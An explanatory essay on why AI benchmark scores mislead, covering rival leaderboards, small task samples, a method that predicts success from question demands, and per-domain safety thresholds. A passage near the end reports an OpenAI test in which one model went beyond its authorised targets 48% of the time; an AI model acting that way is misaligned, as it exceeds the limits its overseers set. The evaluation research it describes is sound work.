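In November 2026, three rankings had three different leaders. PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65. On Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI大模型周榜*, 2026). Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 24-point gap means voters would prefer Carbon to Fable only about 53% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra led the third ranking, GDPx.

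In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they chose domains where they expect the most advanced AI to be most valuable. Their 206 tasks come from eleven domains, including chip design, law and biology. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and criticise other benchmarks for choosing domains by their share of the economy.

Their choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but a city council would learn little from it about which model to buy. The samples are also small. If the tasks are spread evenly, each domain has about 19, so a model that passes half of them could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Kan and colleagues' finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is poor at software engineering is therefore less certain than its overall lead might suggest.

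*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) raises the more fundamental objection that no dataset can represent general ability. It compares benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to display everything in the world, with rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper argues that benchmark developers mostly collect whatever tasks are convenient. For example, researchers competed for years to classify irises and mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or the study of fungi.

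A finite sample can still support a narrower claim. A hospital that wants a model to help write discharge letters could draw 200 at random from last year's, remove the patients' names and have doctors grade the model's versions. The result would be good evidence of how well the model writes similar letters at that hospital, but weak evidence of how well it diagnoses patients.

In cybersecurity, a change of tasks can make a large difference to a system's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. According to noze, the score was 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have learned about the old flaws in training, or the new tasks may be harder. In either case, the perfect score is a poor basis for predicting Astra's success against unfamiliar software.

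### Predicting success from what a task demands

An average is a poor guide to individual questions even within one benchmark. If a model gets 80% on a maths exam, it will probably do better than that on the easiest problem and worse on the hardest, but the average doesn't show by how much. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict success on each question from what it requires:

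1. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or higher on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the question is.
2. The researchers test a model on the questions and find the level on each scale at which it succeeds half the time. These levels form its ability profile.
3. A separate program learns to predict from a question's ratings whether the model will answer it correctly.

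Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability is 2. Its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this shortfall, which a plain average of the four scales would hide.

The scale for length covers a common way of making tests harder, which is to make the questions longer. Getting ten simple sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it requires no better understanding of arithmetic. A model that fails such a question may be error-prone in long answers rather than bad at maths.

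Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and used a program to predict each model's probability of answering a question correctly. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks.

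The method therefore supports some claims about untested tasks, but those claims become less reliable as the tasks become less familiar. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The paper gives nearly the same numbers for those models, 0.88 and 0.87, but as AUROC scores, which are not percentages of correct predictions. The percentage of correct predictions can also be misleading. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would be right 84% of the time without distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

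Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on some reasoning tests and below 15% on others, because the tests demand very different levels of ability. Two reports that seem to disagree about whether a model can reason may therefore both be correct.

The *ADELE technical blog* argues for choosing the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from a population's scores, as factor studies do. A model's profile then doesn't change when researchers add other models to the study. The researchers may choose the wrong abilities, although accurate predictions on new benchmarks are some evidence that they haven't. Applying the method to Astra would require harder questions. It would also require images, sound and computer tasks, because the original questions contain only text.

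A report on a system should let readers judge how closely the test resembles their own work. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 means little without the harness, the scoring rule and the cost. According to ARC Prize, the run with the standard harness scored much lower but cost more, about $26,000. For a test of office work, a report should also say how the testers chose the tasks, whether partly finished work earned credit, how many attempts the model had and which people it was compared with.

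### Why safety thresholds go by domain

According to MindStudio, Astra is the first model OpenAI has classified as reaching its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra's composite score, however, was no higher than its predecessor's.

A model's average score can stay almost the same while one of its abilities becomes dangerous. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten domains, and a model's cybersecurity score rises from 60 to 100 while the other nine stay the same. The index rises by only four points. A regulator who waited for a large rise in the index, or for agreement that the model was AGI, would miss the change.

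Thresholds set for each domain also apply to narrow systems. A program that could break into power stations' computers but do little else would be dangerous without being general. A chatbot that did every office task as well as an average employee might be general by most accounts and still fall below the cybersecurity threshold.

Companies can restrict a dangerous ability without withdrawing the whole system. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Fable widely but limits Mythos mainly to organisations it has verified. Because the underlying model is the same, no measure of its generality could explain why the access rules differ.

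A threshold based on capability doesn't cover what a system tends to do with its abilities. In an OpenAI test without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets 48% of the time on difficult or impossible tasks, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test on its own model, and Astra's result on one kind of task doesn't rule out the behaviour on others. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses Zhou and colleagues' questions in an effort to measure such *propensities* alongside capabilities.

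Aguilera Briones also argues that a company with an interest in the verdict shouldn't be the only one to define and certify the standard. He makes this point about AGI, but it applies equally to a company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI placed its flagship in the most restrictive category, which suggests that it doesn't always choose the convenient answer, but outside testers would still make the classification more trustworthy.

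Thresholds can also miss harms that depend on several domains at once. An attack on a company might require a model to find a software flaw, persuade an employee to open a file and manage the operation for a week. A model could fall just below the threshold for each ability and still carry out the attack. Testing whole attacks as well as separate skills would help catch such cases.
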